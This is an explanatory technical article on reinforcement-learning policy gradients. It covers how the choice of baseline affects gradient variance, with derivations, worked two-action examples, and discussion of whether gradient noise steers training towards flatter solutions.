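# Whether gradient noise from the choice of baseline affects which policy reinforcement learning finds

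## Policy gradients, baselines and the noise in an update

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The program changes its *policy*, the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, or *state*. A policy can be a small table of numbers or a neural network with billions of parameters. Policy-gradient methods improve it by repeatedly moving the parameters a small step in a direction that increases the average reward. Developers of large language models rely heavily on such methods in the later stages of training. In that setting, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

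The training program estimates the uphill direction from a sample of actions, so each update is noisy. To reduce the noise, most policy-gradient methods subtract a number, called the *baseline*, from the reward before computing the update. The standard account is that this leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates vary less, so training reaches the same policy sooner.

In supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled examples, many researchers think gradient noise steers networks towards *flat* solutions, whose performance hardly changes when the parameters move slightly, and that these solutions do better on new data. If something similar happens in reinforcement learning, a baseline that reduces the noise might also weaken its influence on which policy training finds. To judge this, we need to know exactly what the noise is and how much of it a baseline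 controls.

### The REINFORCE estimate

Start with a single decision. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a)$, and a reward $R$ follows. Training aims to raise the average reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R]$. Its gradient, the direction of steepest ascent, is a sum over all actions:

$$\nabla J=\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid a]=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid a]=\mathbb{E}[R\,s(a)],\qquad s(a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a).$$

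Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_\theta(a)$ turns a sum over every possible action into an average over actions that the policy takes, which a program can estimate by sampling. The vector $s(a)$ is the *score*. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (Keane and Gao, 2022) explains that the score points in the direction that most steeply raises the probability of the sampled action, and that the division by $\pi_\theta(a)$ gives unlikely actions extra weight.

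Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to the algorithms that follow from this. With a baseline $b$, the estimate from one sampled action is

$$g=(R-b)\,s(a).$$

The update makes the sampled action more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. In tasks with many steps, $R$ is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from that action onwards, and the estimate adds up one such term per decision. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a response, so every token shares the same $R$, and the score of the whole response is the sum of its tokens' scores.

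### Why the average update stays the same

The proof that a baseline introduces no bias takes two lines. Suppose $b$ does not depend on the sampled action. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,s(a)]=b\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)=b\,\nabla 1=0,$$

$$\text{and so}\quad \mathbb{E}[g]=\mathbb{E}[R\,s(a)]-0=\nabla J .$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so raising some of them must lower others, and the term that the constant $b$ multiplies therefore averages to zero. The baseline may depend on the state, on earlier events, or on other samples. Even an absurd baseline, such as minus a million, gives the right gradient on average.

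The proof assumes that the policy in training also generated the samples, but large language-model systems often generate text with separate software or a slightly old copy of the parameters. The usual correction multiplies each term by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which keeps the estimate unbiased. But engineers commonly clip or truncate the ratio to keep it from growing too large. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the weighted score then no longer averages to zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update. When the ratio covers the whole response, subtracting the average reward of a group of samples removes this effect. With token-by-token ratios, a bias generally remains unless the estimator also subtracts the mean of the weighted score. Because this bias is separate from noise, a comparison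 of two baselines in a clipped system may not isolate the effect of noise, since the average updates may differ too.

### The minimum-variance baseline

*Gradient noise* is the difference between a sampled estimate $g$ and its expected value. Since $g$ is a vector, the usual single number for its size is the total variance, the sum of the variances of its components:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g)=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\,|s|^2\big]-|\nabla J|^2 .$$

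The second term does not contain $b$. The first is a quadratic in $b$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the baseline with the least variance:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,|s|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[|s|^2\big]} .$$

This is an average of the rewards, with each action weighted by its probability times its squared score. It generally differs from the plain average reward, which researchers took some time to recognize. According to *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001), Richard Sutton proposed the average reward on intuitive grounds in 1984, Peter Dayan derived the optimal baseline for two actions in 1990, and Williams still found "no basis for choosing" among baselines in 1992.

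How much does a wrong baseline cost? Write $b=b^*+d$, where $d$ is the *baseline error* relative to $b^*$, and expand the square. The cross term is $-2d\,\mathbb{E}[(R-b^*)|s|^2]$, which is zero by the definition of $b^*$. What remains is

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_b)=\mathrm{Var}(g_{b^*})+d^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[|s|^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(g_{b^*})+d^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,F .$$

Here $F=\mathbb{E}[s\,s^{\top}]$ is the *Fisher matrix*, which measures how strongly changes in the parameters alter the action probabilities, and $\mathrm{tr}\,F$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001) proved a result of this form for baselines that vary with the state, in which the variance is the optimal variance plus a weighted squared distance from the optimal baseline.

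The formula is a parabola, so a baseline that is too high adds exactly as much variance as one that is too low by the same amount. The variance added by an error of a given size depends only on the policy, through $\mathrm{tr}\,F$. The rewards affect the added variance only through $b^*$.

The baseline that most practitioners aim for is the *value baseline*, $V$, the policy's expected return from the current state. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, derive the gap between the two:

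$$b^*-V=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(R,|s|^2\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[|s|^2\big]} .$$

So the value baseline is optimal when the reward and the squared score are uncorrelated. They are uncorrelated if every action's score has the same length. Keane and Gao give this sufficient condition for single-sample updates, but expect it to hardly ever hold exactly. They also construct examples in which the optimal baseline is arbitrarily better than the value baseline, but report that the two usually reduce variance about equally well.

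Long tasks can also shrink the gap. Weaver and Tao studied an endless stream of rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and found that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Most of the rewards in a long return arrive after the action's effect has faded, so they have little connection with the size of that action's score. In a three-state test problem, the best constant went from about 0.6 times the average reward at $\gamma=0.4$ to very nearly the average at $\gamma=0.99$.

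### A worked example with two actions

A minimal example has two actions, a better one with reward 1 and a worse one with reward 0, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$. The policy chooses the better action with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. (Chung and colleagues use the same problem with a different update rule.) Suppose training has gone fairly well and $p=0.9$.

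The score of the better action is $1-p=0.1$, and the score of the worse action is $-p=-0.9$. One sample therefore gives $g=0.1(1-b)$ with probability 0.9 and $g=0.9\,b$ with probability 0.1. The average is $0.09(1-b)+0.09\,b=0.09$ for any $b$, as already proved. The variance depends on $\mathrm{tr}\,F=p(1-p)=0.09$ and $b^*=0.009/0.09=0.1$. With two actions and fixed rewards, the optimal baseline removes all the noise, so the total variance is $0.09\,(b-0.1)^2$.

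| Baseline $b$ | Update after the better action | Update after the worse action | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (minimum-variance) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0 (no baseline) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9 (value baseline) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.0576 |
| −0.7 (mirror image of 0.9) | 0.17 | −0.63 | 0.09 | 0.0576 |

At $p=0.9$, the value baseline is 64 times noisier than no baseline. For these rewards the minimum-variance baseline is $1-p$ and the value baseline is $p$, so they coincide at $p=0.5$ and move apart as the policy improves. Once $p$ passes two thirds, zero is closer to the optimum than the value baseline is. This happens because of the covariance term above, since the better action earns more and, being likely, has a small score.

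People use the value baseline because it moves with the rewards. If we add 100 to both rewards, the better action still beats the worse one by 1, and the mean gradient is still 0.09. But the minimum-variance baseline rises to 100.1, so training with $b=0$ now has a baseline error of about 100 and a variance of $0.09\times100.1^2$, or about 902. The value baseline rises to 100.9, and its variance is still 0.0576.

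Averaging samples divides the variance by their number, so bringing the typical error of the estimate down to the size of the gradient itself takes about 7 samples with the value baseline and about 111,000 with none. Real reward scales have arbitrary zero points, and a value baseline removes that arbitrariness. It can therefore prevent very high variance even when it is mediocre compared with $b^*$.

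### Where the noise comes from

The example left out most of the randomness in real training, where a single-sample estimate in state $x$ varies for several reasons and a baseline affects only some of them.

- The policy samples its actions. Two samples from the same state push the parameters in different directions because they involve different actions. This is the noise in the worked example, and it is the part that a baseline can reduce. With more than two actions it usually cannot reduce it to zero. For three actions with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0, one softmax parameter each and equal probabilities, the best baseline is about 0.57, and a variance of about 0.059 survives it.
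- The environment is random. The same action in the same state can lead to different returns. This contributes $\mathbb{E}\big[|s|^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x,a)\big]$, in which $b$ does not appear. If a coin flip added or subtracted 1 from each reward in the two-action example, the variance would rise by 0.09 under every baseline in the table.
- Training samples states, or prompts. Each prompt has its own average gradient, and a batch contains only some of the prompts. A baseline leaves those per-prompt averages unchanged, so it cannot touch the differences between them.
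- The baseline itself has errors. A program has to estimate it, and an error $d$ that is independent of the sampled action adds $d^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$ in that state. Better estimation removes this noise if the target is $b^*$. If the target is the value baseline, perfect estimation still leaves the gap between $V$ and $b^*$.

Larger batches reduce all the sources of noise in an update, whereas a baseline affects only the noise from sampling actions. "Noisier training" can therefore refer to quite different interventions, and an experiment on batch size is by itself weak evidence about baselines.

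### Baselines in practice

Few training systems compute $b^*$, because it requires the squared length of each sample's score, and for a large network the score is a vector with one entry per parameter. *KL for a KL* (2026) is a paper on training one language model on its own text with another model's token-by-token evaluations. It derives the optimal baseline and notes that this is a weighted form of the value function, but uses the value function itself because that is common practice.

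The classic way to obtain a value baseline is to train a *critic*, a second network that predicts the return from the current state. Keane and Gao describe updating the critic after each batch to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the observed returns, then using the new predictions as the policy's baseline. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), one of the most widely used algorithms, works this way. In PPO, the critic's predictions often also replace part of the observed return. This introduces bias, because errors in the predicted return do not average out the way errors in the baseline do.

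A critic for a language model can be as large as the model. Many developers avoid the expense with a *group-mean baseline*: sample several answers to the same prompt and subtract their average reward from each. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the best-known method of this kind, GRPO, as REINFORCE with this baseline in place of PPO's critic. (They also call the value function the variance-minimizing baseline. That is a common statement, and the two-action example shows that it is false in general.)

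The group mean includes the answer's own reward, so it depends on the sampled action. Han and Hu show that this has only a small effect. Suppose the group has $G$ answers, all sampled from the current policy. If each answer's baseline is the average reward of the other answers, the estimate is unbiased, and the group-mean estimate equals that estimate multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. With eight answers, the updates are one eighth too small, which a slightly larger step size corrects.

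Han and Hu also give the exact variance, so the two-action example can serve as a test. With eight samples and the exact value as the baseline, the variance of the averaged estimate is 0.0072. With the average of the other seven samples as the baseline, it is 0.0075. Estimating the value from so few samples therefore adds little variance here. Nearly all of the noise comes from using the value as the baseline instead of $b^*$, which would give zero variance. When every answer in a group receives the same reward, the group contributes no gradient, as Mishra and colleagues note. At $p=0.9$ this happens to 43% of groups of eight.

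For language models, the value may differ considerably from $b^*$. Han and Hu note that the squared score grows with response length and that length tends to correlate with reward, so the covariance term is unlikely to be negligible and the mean reward "may be far from optimal". This argument rests on the formula and a known tendency in the data, not on a measurement of the gap.

Optimization theory, as Chung and colleagues summarize it, holds that variance reduces the progress of each step, so a poor baseline would slow training. Some evidence supports this view. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms* reports that, for a method that perturbs a policy's weights at random, the signal-to-noise ratio is a good predictor of long-term learning performance. But training consists of many updates, and each one changes the policy that generates the next sample. In the table,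 the baselines 0.9 and −0.7 give updates with the same mean and variance, yet after the worse action is sampled, 0.9 moves the policy towards the better action and −0.7 moves it away. This raises the question of whether the noise that a baseline leaves in the updates affects which result training reaches, as well as how fast it gets there.

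## The case that baseline noise favours some policies over others

A large network can usually earn the same training reward with many different parameter settings. Some of these settings produce identical behaviour on every prompt, while others match on the training prompts but differ on new ones. Once the reward is as high as it can go, the average gradient is zero at all of them, so the average update doesn't favour any one of them. The noise in the gradient might, however. If a small random change to the parameters lowers the reward a lot at a fragile setting and hardly at all at a robust one, then a training run with repeated random changes will have trouble staying at the fragile setting.

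A baseline controls the size of some of those displacements. On this view, a better baseline makes it easier for training to stay in fragile settings, so it can end at policies that noisier updates would have moved it away from.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about baselines. Chung and colleagues reach a similar-sounding conclusion, that the choice of baseline can determine whether an algorithm converges, but they hold that curvature and noise are not enough to explain why. The case below therefore extends results from supervised learning, where researchers have worked out several ways noise can favour some solutions over others.

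### Large batches and sharp minima

In supervised learning, training reduces a *loss*, the network's average error on its training examples, so a minimum of the loss corresponds to a peak of the reward in reinforcement learning. Gradient descent computes each step from the whole training set, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small batch of examples. This adds noise to each step, and smaller batches add more.

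The debate about flatness became prominent after Keskar and colleagues (2017) published experiments on batch size in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, credit that work with observing that SGD often does better on new data than gradient descent and tends to end in flat minima. Combined with an idea from the 1990s that flat minima generalize well, these observations became the most popular explanation of why noisy training works. In the usual account, noise lets the parameters climb over barriers and out of sharp minima.

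Faster training does not explain the benefit. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that the step size with the best test accuracy is often larger than the one with the lowest training loss, even when smaller steps have ample computing time to catch up. But Roberts (2018), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, cites evidence that adding noise of equal strength in every direction to full-batch gradient descent does not improve generalization. If that is right, the direction of the noise matters as well as its amount, which makes it harder to reason about baselines from total variance alone.

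More recent papers mostly mention the link between noise and flatness as background. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes it as widely observed that SGD noise helps to find flat minima, citing studies from 2019 to 2022. *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (2026) repeats the claim, citing work from 2017 and 2018. Neither statement comes with a new test, and experiments in which no training example repeats have since challenged the claim.

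Some researchers who train language models now optimize for flatness directly instead of relying on noise. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses sharpness-aware minimization, a method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss, and claims the first use of it in the later stages of language-model training. Whether or not flat policies prove useful, these methods don't show how much flatness ordinary gradient noise produces.

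### Why SGD cannot stay at a sharp minimum

The best-developed mechanism concerns stability, and a model with one parameter and two training examples is enough to show it. Suppose both examples have zero loss at the same parameter value. At a distance $\delta$ from that value, example $i$ has loss $\tfrac12 h_i\delta^2$, where $h_i$ is the example's curvature. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on that example multiplies the distance by $1-\eta h_i$.

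Suppose the two curvatures are 0 and 2 at a sharper minimum, and 0 and 1 at a flatter one. With $\eta=1.5$, gradient descent converges at both, because it uses the average curvature and so multiplies the distance to the minimum by $-0.5$ at the sharper one and $0.25$ at the flatter one. SGD picks an example at random, so at the sharper minimum it multiplies the distance by either 1 or $-2$, and the mean squared distance grows by a factor of $(1+4)/2=2.5$ at every step.

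| Change in mean squared distance per step | Sharper minimum | Flatter minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | × 0.25 | × 0.06 |
| SGD, one random example per step | × 2.5 | × 0.63 |
| SGD, average of four random draws per step | × 0.81 | × 0.20 |

Both minima fit the data perfectly, but with one example per step SGD can settle only at the flatter one. Averaging four draws quiets the noise enough for it to settle at the sharper one too. (Replace "averaging four draws" with "a better baseline" and this is the whole argument of the section in miniature.)

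Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, prove a general version for squared-error loss and networks with enough parameters to fit every example. Their measure of sharpness is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its Frobenius norm $\|H\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If SGD is stable at a zero-loss minimum, then

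$$\|H\|_F\le\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{B}{\mu_0}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $B$ is the batch size, and $\mu_0$ is a lower bound on how well the noise lines up with the curvature. In the toy example this alignment factor is exactly 1 at both minima. With one example per step the limit is $1/1.5\approx0.67$, which excludes the average curvature of 1 and admits 0.5. With four draws the limit doubles to 1.33 and admits both.

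The proof tracks the expected loss over one step. Noise with covariance $\Sigma/B$ adds $\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)/2B$ to the expected loss, where $\mathrm{tr}$ (the trace) again sums the diagonal entries. For squared error, $\Sigma$ is roughly $2L\,H$, where $L$ is the current loss, because examples with larger errors produce larger gradients, and those gradients lie along the directions in which the network's outputs change fastest. With this value of $\Sigma$, the noise adds about $\eta^2\|H\|_F^2/B$ times the current loss. If that multiple exceeds 1, the loss grows exponentially, however close to the minimum the run began.

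The argument depends on both factors in $\Sigma\approx2L\,H$. Because the noise grows with the loss $L$, a displacement uphill makes the next displacement larger, whereas Wu and colleagues show that noise of bounded size produces at most a linear rise in the expected loss. The factor $H$ concentrates the noise along steep directions, so most of it affects the loss. If the same total variance were spread evenly over all directions, most of the noise would push along directions where the loss hardly changes, and the limit on sharpness would loosen as the network grew.

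They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with all explicit regularization switched off. To isolate the effect of noise, they let gradient descent nearly converge at a sharp minimum and then switched to SGD with the same step size. In the smaller models, SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps, and the escape was also exponentially fast in the larger VGG-19 and ResNet-110 networks. The alignment hardly depended on model size, falling only from about 1.05 to 1.0 in one convolutional network as the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. The measured sharpness of the trained VGG networks was also close to the theoretical limit, so the limit does seem to restrict sharpness in practice.

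The 2022 paper strongly supports its claim about where SGD can stay, but gives weaker reasons to want SGD to stay there, because it leaves open whether a small Frobenius norm makes a network generalize.

### Noisy labels and the drift towards flatness

Stability rules out minima that are too sharp but does not distinguish among the rest. Random errors in the training targets have a more continuous effect, because they keep the parameters moving in a particular direction after the network has fitted the data.

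Take a model with two parameters, $f=uv$, that has to output 1. Every point on the curve $uv=1$ fits perfectly. There the trace of the Hessian is $u^2+v^2$, which is smallest, at 2, where $u=v=1$, and grows without limit as one parameter gets large and the other small. Now add a random error $\varepsilon$, equal to $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, to the target at each step. With $e=uv-1-\varepsilon$ for the apparent error, SGD on half the squared error gives

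$$u'=u-\eta\,e\,v,\qquad v'=v-\eta\,e\,u,$$

$$\text{so}\quad u'^2-v'^2=(1-\eta^2e^2)\,(u^2-v^2).$$

The terms of first order in $\eta$ cancel, and what remains is exact. Without label noise, $e$ goes to zero once the model fits, and the imbalance $u^2-v^2$ stops changing. With label noise, the average of $e^2$ is at least $\sigma^2$. For small steps, the imbalance therefore keeps shrinking, by a fraction of at least $\eta^2\sigma^2$ per step on average, until $u$ and $v$ are equal in size, which is the flattest point on the curve.

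Suppose the run starts at $u=2$, $v=0.5$, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.5$. The trace is initially 4.25 and the imbalance is 3.75. The expected imbalance halves within about 280 steps, and the trace falls towards 2. This drift towards flatness is a second-order effect of many noisy updates that cancel to first order, none of which points towards flatness on its own.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove that this happens well beyond the toy model. SGD with label noise behaves as if it were minimizing

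$$L+\lambda R,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B},\qquad R\approx\tfrac14\,\mathrm{tr}\,H \ \text{ for small steps.}$$

For $f=uv$ and $B=1$, this penalty gives the same rate of shrinkage, $\eta^2\sigma^2$ per step. Intuitively, label noise makes the parameters jitter around a point in the valley of perfect fits. If the valley is narrower in one direction along its floor, its walls are steeper there, so the jitter pushes the parameters towards the wider part on average. At larger step sizes, the penalty is also disproportionately large for the steepest directions.

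This only works if the noise persists. When a network fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, so choosing a random batch adds no noise. Damian and colleagues note that ordinary minibatch SGD stays at a bad solution if it starts there with zero loss. In *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) study how noise moves the parameters along the set of perfect fits in the limit of small steps. They prove that *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network, does this on a time scale of $1/(\eta\sigma^2)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Label noise takes about $1/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$ steps. Minibatch noise alone produces no motion on either time scale, and they conclude that regularization requires some additional noise.

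This result and the stability result concern different regimes, so they do not contradict each other. The limit on sharpness is proportional to $1/\eta$, so it disappears as the steps shrink, and a run that sits exactly at a sharp minimum has no displacement for the instability to amplify. At realistic step sizes, a run never sits exactly there. Still, the small-step result means that "SGD noise finds flat minima" is too imprecise to use as a premise. The effect depends on whether the noise persists at the solution, and whether the noise that a baseline controls does so is a separate question.

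### A penalty from finite steps

Baseline noise can also favour some policies over others because each step starts where the last one finished. This effect requires no escape and no jitter at the end of training.

Suppose that training uses two batches, with gradients $g_0$ and $g_1$ at the starting point. The step on the first batch moves the parameters by $-\eta g_0$. By the time the second batch comes up, its gradient has changed to about $g_1-\eta H_1g_0$, where $H_1$ is that batch's Hessian. The two steps together therefore contain an extra term, $\eta^2H_1g_0$. Average over the two possible orders and the extra term becomes

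$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,(H_1g_0+H_0g_1)=\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_0\cdot g_1).$$

So on average, shuffled SGD moves slightly towards parameters at which the batches agree about which way is downhill.

Smith and colleagues carry this calculation through a whole *epoch*, one pass through the training data in $m$ batches with each example appearing once. To this order, the average position of the parameters follows smooth descent on a modified loss, the original loss $L$ plus a penalty:

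$$L+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k}|g_k|^2 \;=\; L+\frac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k}|g_k-\nabla L|^2 .$$

Full-batch gradient descent also has the $|\nabla L|^2$ penalty, which steers it away from steep regions. The last term, the variance of the batch gradients, exists only because of noise, and it steers training away from regions where the gradients differ between batches. Roberts had derived a closely related result three years earlier by comparing two half-batch steps with two full-batch steps. The difference pushes the parameters towards a smaller trace of the gradient covariance. Roberts writes that "SGD noise not only leads to diffusion, but also to drift," but the paper reports no experiments. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, adding the penalty explicitly to the loss improved the test accuracy of networks trained with small steps, as one would expect if larger steps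 had been applying it implicitly.

One reason for caution is that the derivation drops terms that are small only if the step size times the number of batches per epoch is small, and Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation. More importantly for selection, if a network can fit every example, then every $g_k$ is zero at every perfect fit, and so is the penalty. The penalty therefore cannot rank the perfect fits against one another. It can affect which one training reaches only by changing the path training takes. Wu and Su raise the related objection that the analysis holds for a limited stretch of training, whereas the preference for certain minima is a long-run property.

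### What a better baseline would do

If these mechanisms carried over unchanged, a baseline that cut the noise variance to a quarter would act like a batch four times as large, because batch size enters the stability limit only through the variance, which is proportional to $1/B$. Training could then settle at twice the sharpness. The label-noise penalty and the variance penalty would fall to a quarter, since both are proportional to the variance. In the two-action example with fixed rewards, the minimum-variance baseline removes the noise completely, so it would also remove the filter.

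Step size also appears in all of these formulas, and larger steps lower the stability limit and strengthen both penalties. Training with larger steps because the gradient is less noisy would therefore restore some of the filter that the better baseline removed. So any test of this view has to hold the step size fixed, or at least report it.

This argument assumes that gradient noise from sampling actions points in the same directions as gradient noise in supervised learning, and that it grows and shrinks in the same way near a solution. It also assumes that most of the gradient noise comes from sampling actions, which is the only source of noise a baseline can reduce.

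### Flat parameters and flat functions

The most serious objection to the argument from supervised learning is that flatness depends on the parameters, and many different parameter settings can produce the same function. Wu and Su attribute this objection to Dinh and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*. In a network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, we can multiply all the weights coming into a unit by 10 and divide all those going out by 10. The network still computes the same function, but its sharpness can change enormously.

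The model $f=uv$ has the same symmetry. The Hessian trace is 2 at $u=v=1$ and about 100 at $u=10$, $v=0.1$, but the output is 1 at both points. So we cannot tell from sharpness alone whether a network will do well on new data. The example is also a reason for caution about the drift in the previous sections, because label noise reliably moves $u$ and $v$ a long way along their curve towards flatter points without changing what the model predicts. If the parameters belonged to a policy, the noise would only be selecting among parameter settings that give the same policy.

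One reply is to use a measure of flatness that rescaling doesn't change. Wu and Su list several proposals, including the *relative flatness* of Petzka and colleagues (2021). The basic idea is to measure a displacement relative to the size of the weight being displaced. In $f=uv$ the curvature in the direction of $u$ is $v^2$, and multiplying it by $u^2$ gives $(uv)^2=1$ everywhere on the curve, so all the perfect fits count as equally flat, as they should. This helps defend the idea that flat functions generalize, but it helps less with the idea that noise finds them, because the stability limit and the label-noise penalty concern the ordinary Hessian, which rescaling does change.

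Wu and Su offer a better answer. They accept that a good function can have sharp parameters, and argue that a bad function cannot have flat ones, at least in the models they study. The clearest case is a row of $f=uv$ models side by side, which they call a diagonal linear network. It predicts $\sum_j a_jb_jx_j$ from inputs $x_j$, so its effective coefficients are the products $a_jb_j$. With enough varied data, the trace of the Hessian is close to $\sum_j(a_j^2+b_j^2)$, and

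$$\sum_j(a_j^2+b_j^2)\;\ge\;2\sum_j|a_jb_j| .$$

They also show that SGD with a batch size of 1 is stable only where the trace is at most $2/\eta$. The sizes of the effective coefficients can therefore sum to at most about $1/\eta$, and no rescaling can avoid this limit. For gradient descent, a similar limit applies only to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the curvature in the steepest direction), so all the coefficients can be moderately large at once.

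In their experiment, the true rule used 3 of 1,000 inputs and there were only 300 training examples, so many different rules fitted the data. As they increased the step size, the test error of SGD fell substantially, while that of gradient descent barely changed. The competing rules disagree on new inputs, so the selection is among functions, not just parameters. This is the kind of result needed to support the view about baselines. However, it comes from a linear model with squared error, and they deliberately started the model from large random weights because small ones are known to favour simple rules even without noise.

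### Wide peaks in policy search

*On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* (Bedi, Parayil and colleagues, 2021) is the closest work to such a theory within reinforcement learning. It studies tasks with continuous actions, such as how fast to drive a car. Policies for these tasks usually draw actions from a Gaussian distribution around a learned centre. The paper instead uses distributions with *heavy tails*, which produce actions far from the centre much more often. The tail index $\alpha$ measures how heavy the tails are, with lower values meaning heavier tails. It is 2 for the Gaussian and 1 for the Cauchy, a common heavy-tailed distribution.

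Their model of training is a steady climb up the average return $J$ plus random jumps with the same tail index:

$$d\theta=\nabla J\,dt+\epsilon\,dL^{\alpha},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the scale of the noise and $L^\alpha$ is the random process that generates the jumps. They then ask how long the parameters take to leave a peak of half-width $a$. Under Gaussian noise, leaving takes a long run of small moves that all happen to go downhill, and the expected time grows exponentially with the height of the peak divided by $\epsilon^2$. Under heavy-tailed noise, a single jump longer than $a$ is enough, and the time grows only like $(a/\epsilon)^\alpha$, a polynomial.

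With Cauchy noise, halving $\epsilon$ doubles the time to leave a peak, whereas with Gaussian noise it quadruples the exponent in the expression for that time. Under heavy tails, the time depends on a peak's width and not on its height, so training spends more time on wide peaks. However, the guaranteed rate of approach to some point of zero gradient is slower for heavy-tailed policies than for Gaussian ones. Bedi and colleagues argue that leaving bad peaks sooner is worth the slower rate.

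Their main test puts a car between two hills, with a goal worth 10 points nearby and another worth 500 on the far side. The Cauchy policy learned to reach the larger reward, while the Gaussian policy got stuck at the smaller one. That fits the theory, but a Cauchy policy also tries more extreme actions, so it could have found the distant goal without a large jump in its parameters. The two goals also differ fiftyfold in reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about how noise would affect which policy is learned when the policies earn the same reward.

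The theory's assumptions also limit how well it applies to this question. It assumes finitely many separate peaks, while the supervised results concern connected sets of equally good solutions. It also assumes heavy-tailed gradient noise rather than deriving it. Bedi and colleagues support this assumption by estimating tail indices during training. In a simple one-dimensional game, the estimates settled near 0.2 for the Cauchy policy and near 1 for the Gaussian. But they also observe that the score of a Cauchy policy is bounded, and a bounded score multiplied by a bounded reward cannot make a single decision's contribution heavy-tailed. The distribution of actions is therefore linked less directly to the distribution of updates than the theory assumes.

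The noise in this theory comes from the class of policies, not the baseline. The designer sets the tail index by choosing a Cauchy distribution over a Gaussian. The algorithm multiplies the scores by raw rewards and has no baseline. Adding one would change how strongly each sampled action moves the parameters, but not the distribution of actions for a given set of parameters. If a baseline affected the choice between peaks in this model, it would most plausibly do so through the scale $\epsilon$, which Bedi and colleagues tie to the step size and never vary through a baseline.

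## The case that noise costs time and changes nothing else

On the standard view, the extra noise from a poor baseline only slows training. A noisier run deviates more from the same path and needs smaller steps or more samples, but it ends with the same kind of policy. A short calculation explains why variance seems to have no other effect, but the evidence for this comes from experiments on supervised networks.

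### What the progress bound guarantees

Assume that the average return $J$ is *smooth*: moving the parameters a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most $\beta r$, for some constant $\beta$. A step $\eta g$ can then fall short of the straight-line prediction by at most $\tfrac12\beta\eta^2|g|^2$. The average of $g$ is $\nabla J$ and the average of $|g|^2$ is $|\nabla J|^2+\mathrm{Var}(g)$, so

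$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta+\eta g)]-J(\theta)\;\ge\;\eta\Big(1-\frac{\beta\eta}{2}\Big)|\nabla J|^2-\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(g).$$

The first term is a gain that doesn't depend on the baseline. The second is a loss proportional to the variance. With the best choice of $\eta$, the guaranteed gain per step is

$$\frac{|\nabla J|^2}{2\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}(g)/|\nabla J|^2}.$$

In the two-action example at $p=0.9$, the ratio in the denominator is about 7 for the value baseline, so noise makes the guaranteed gain about 8 times smaller.

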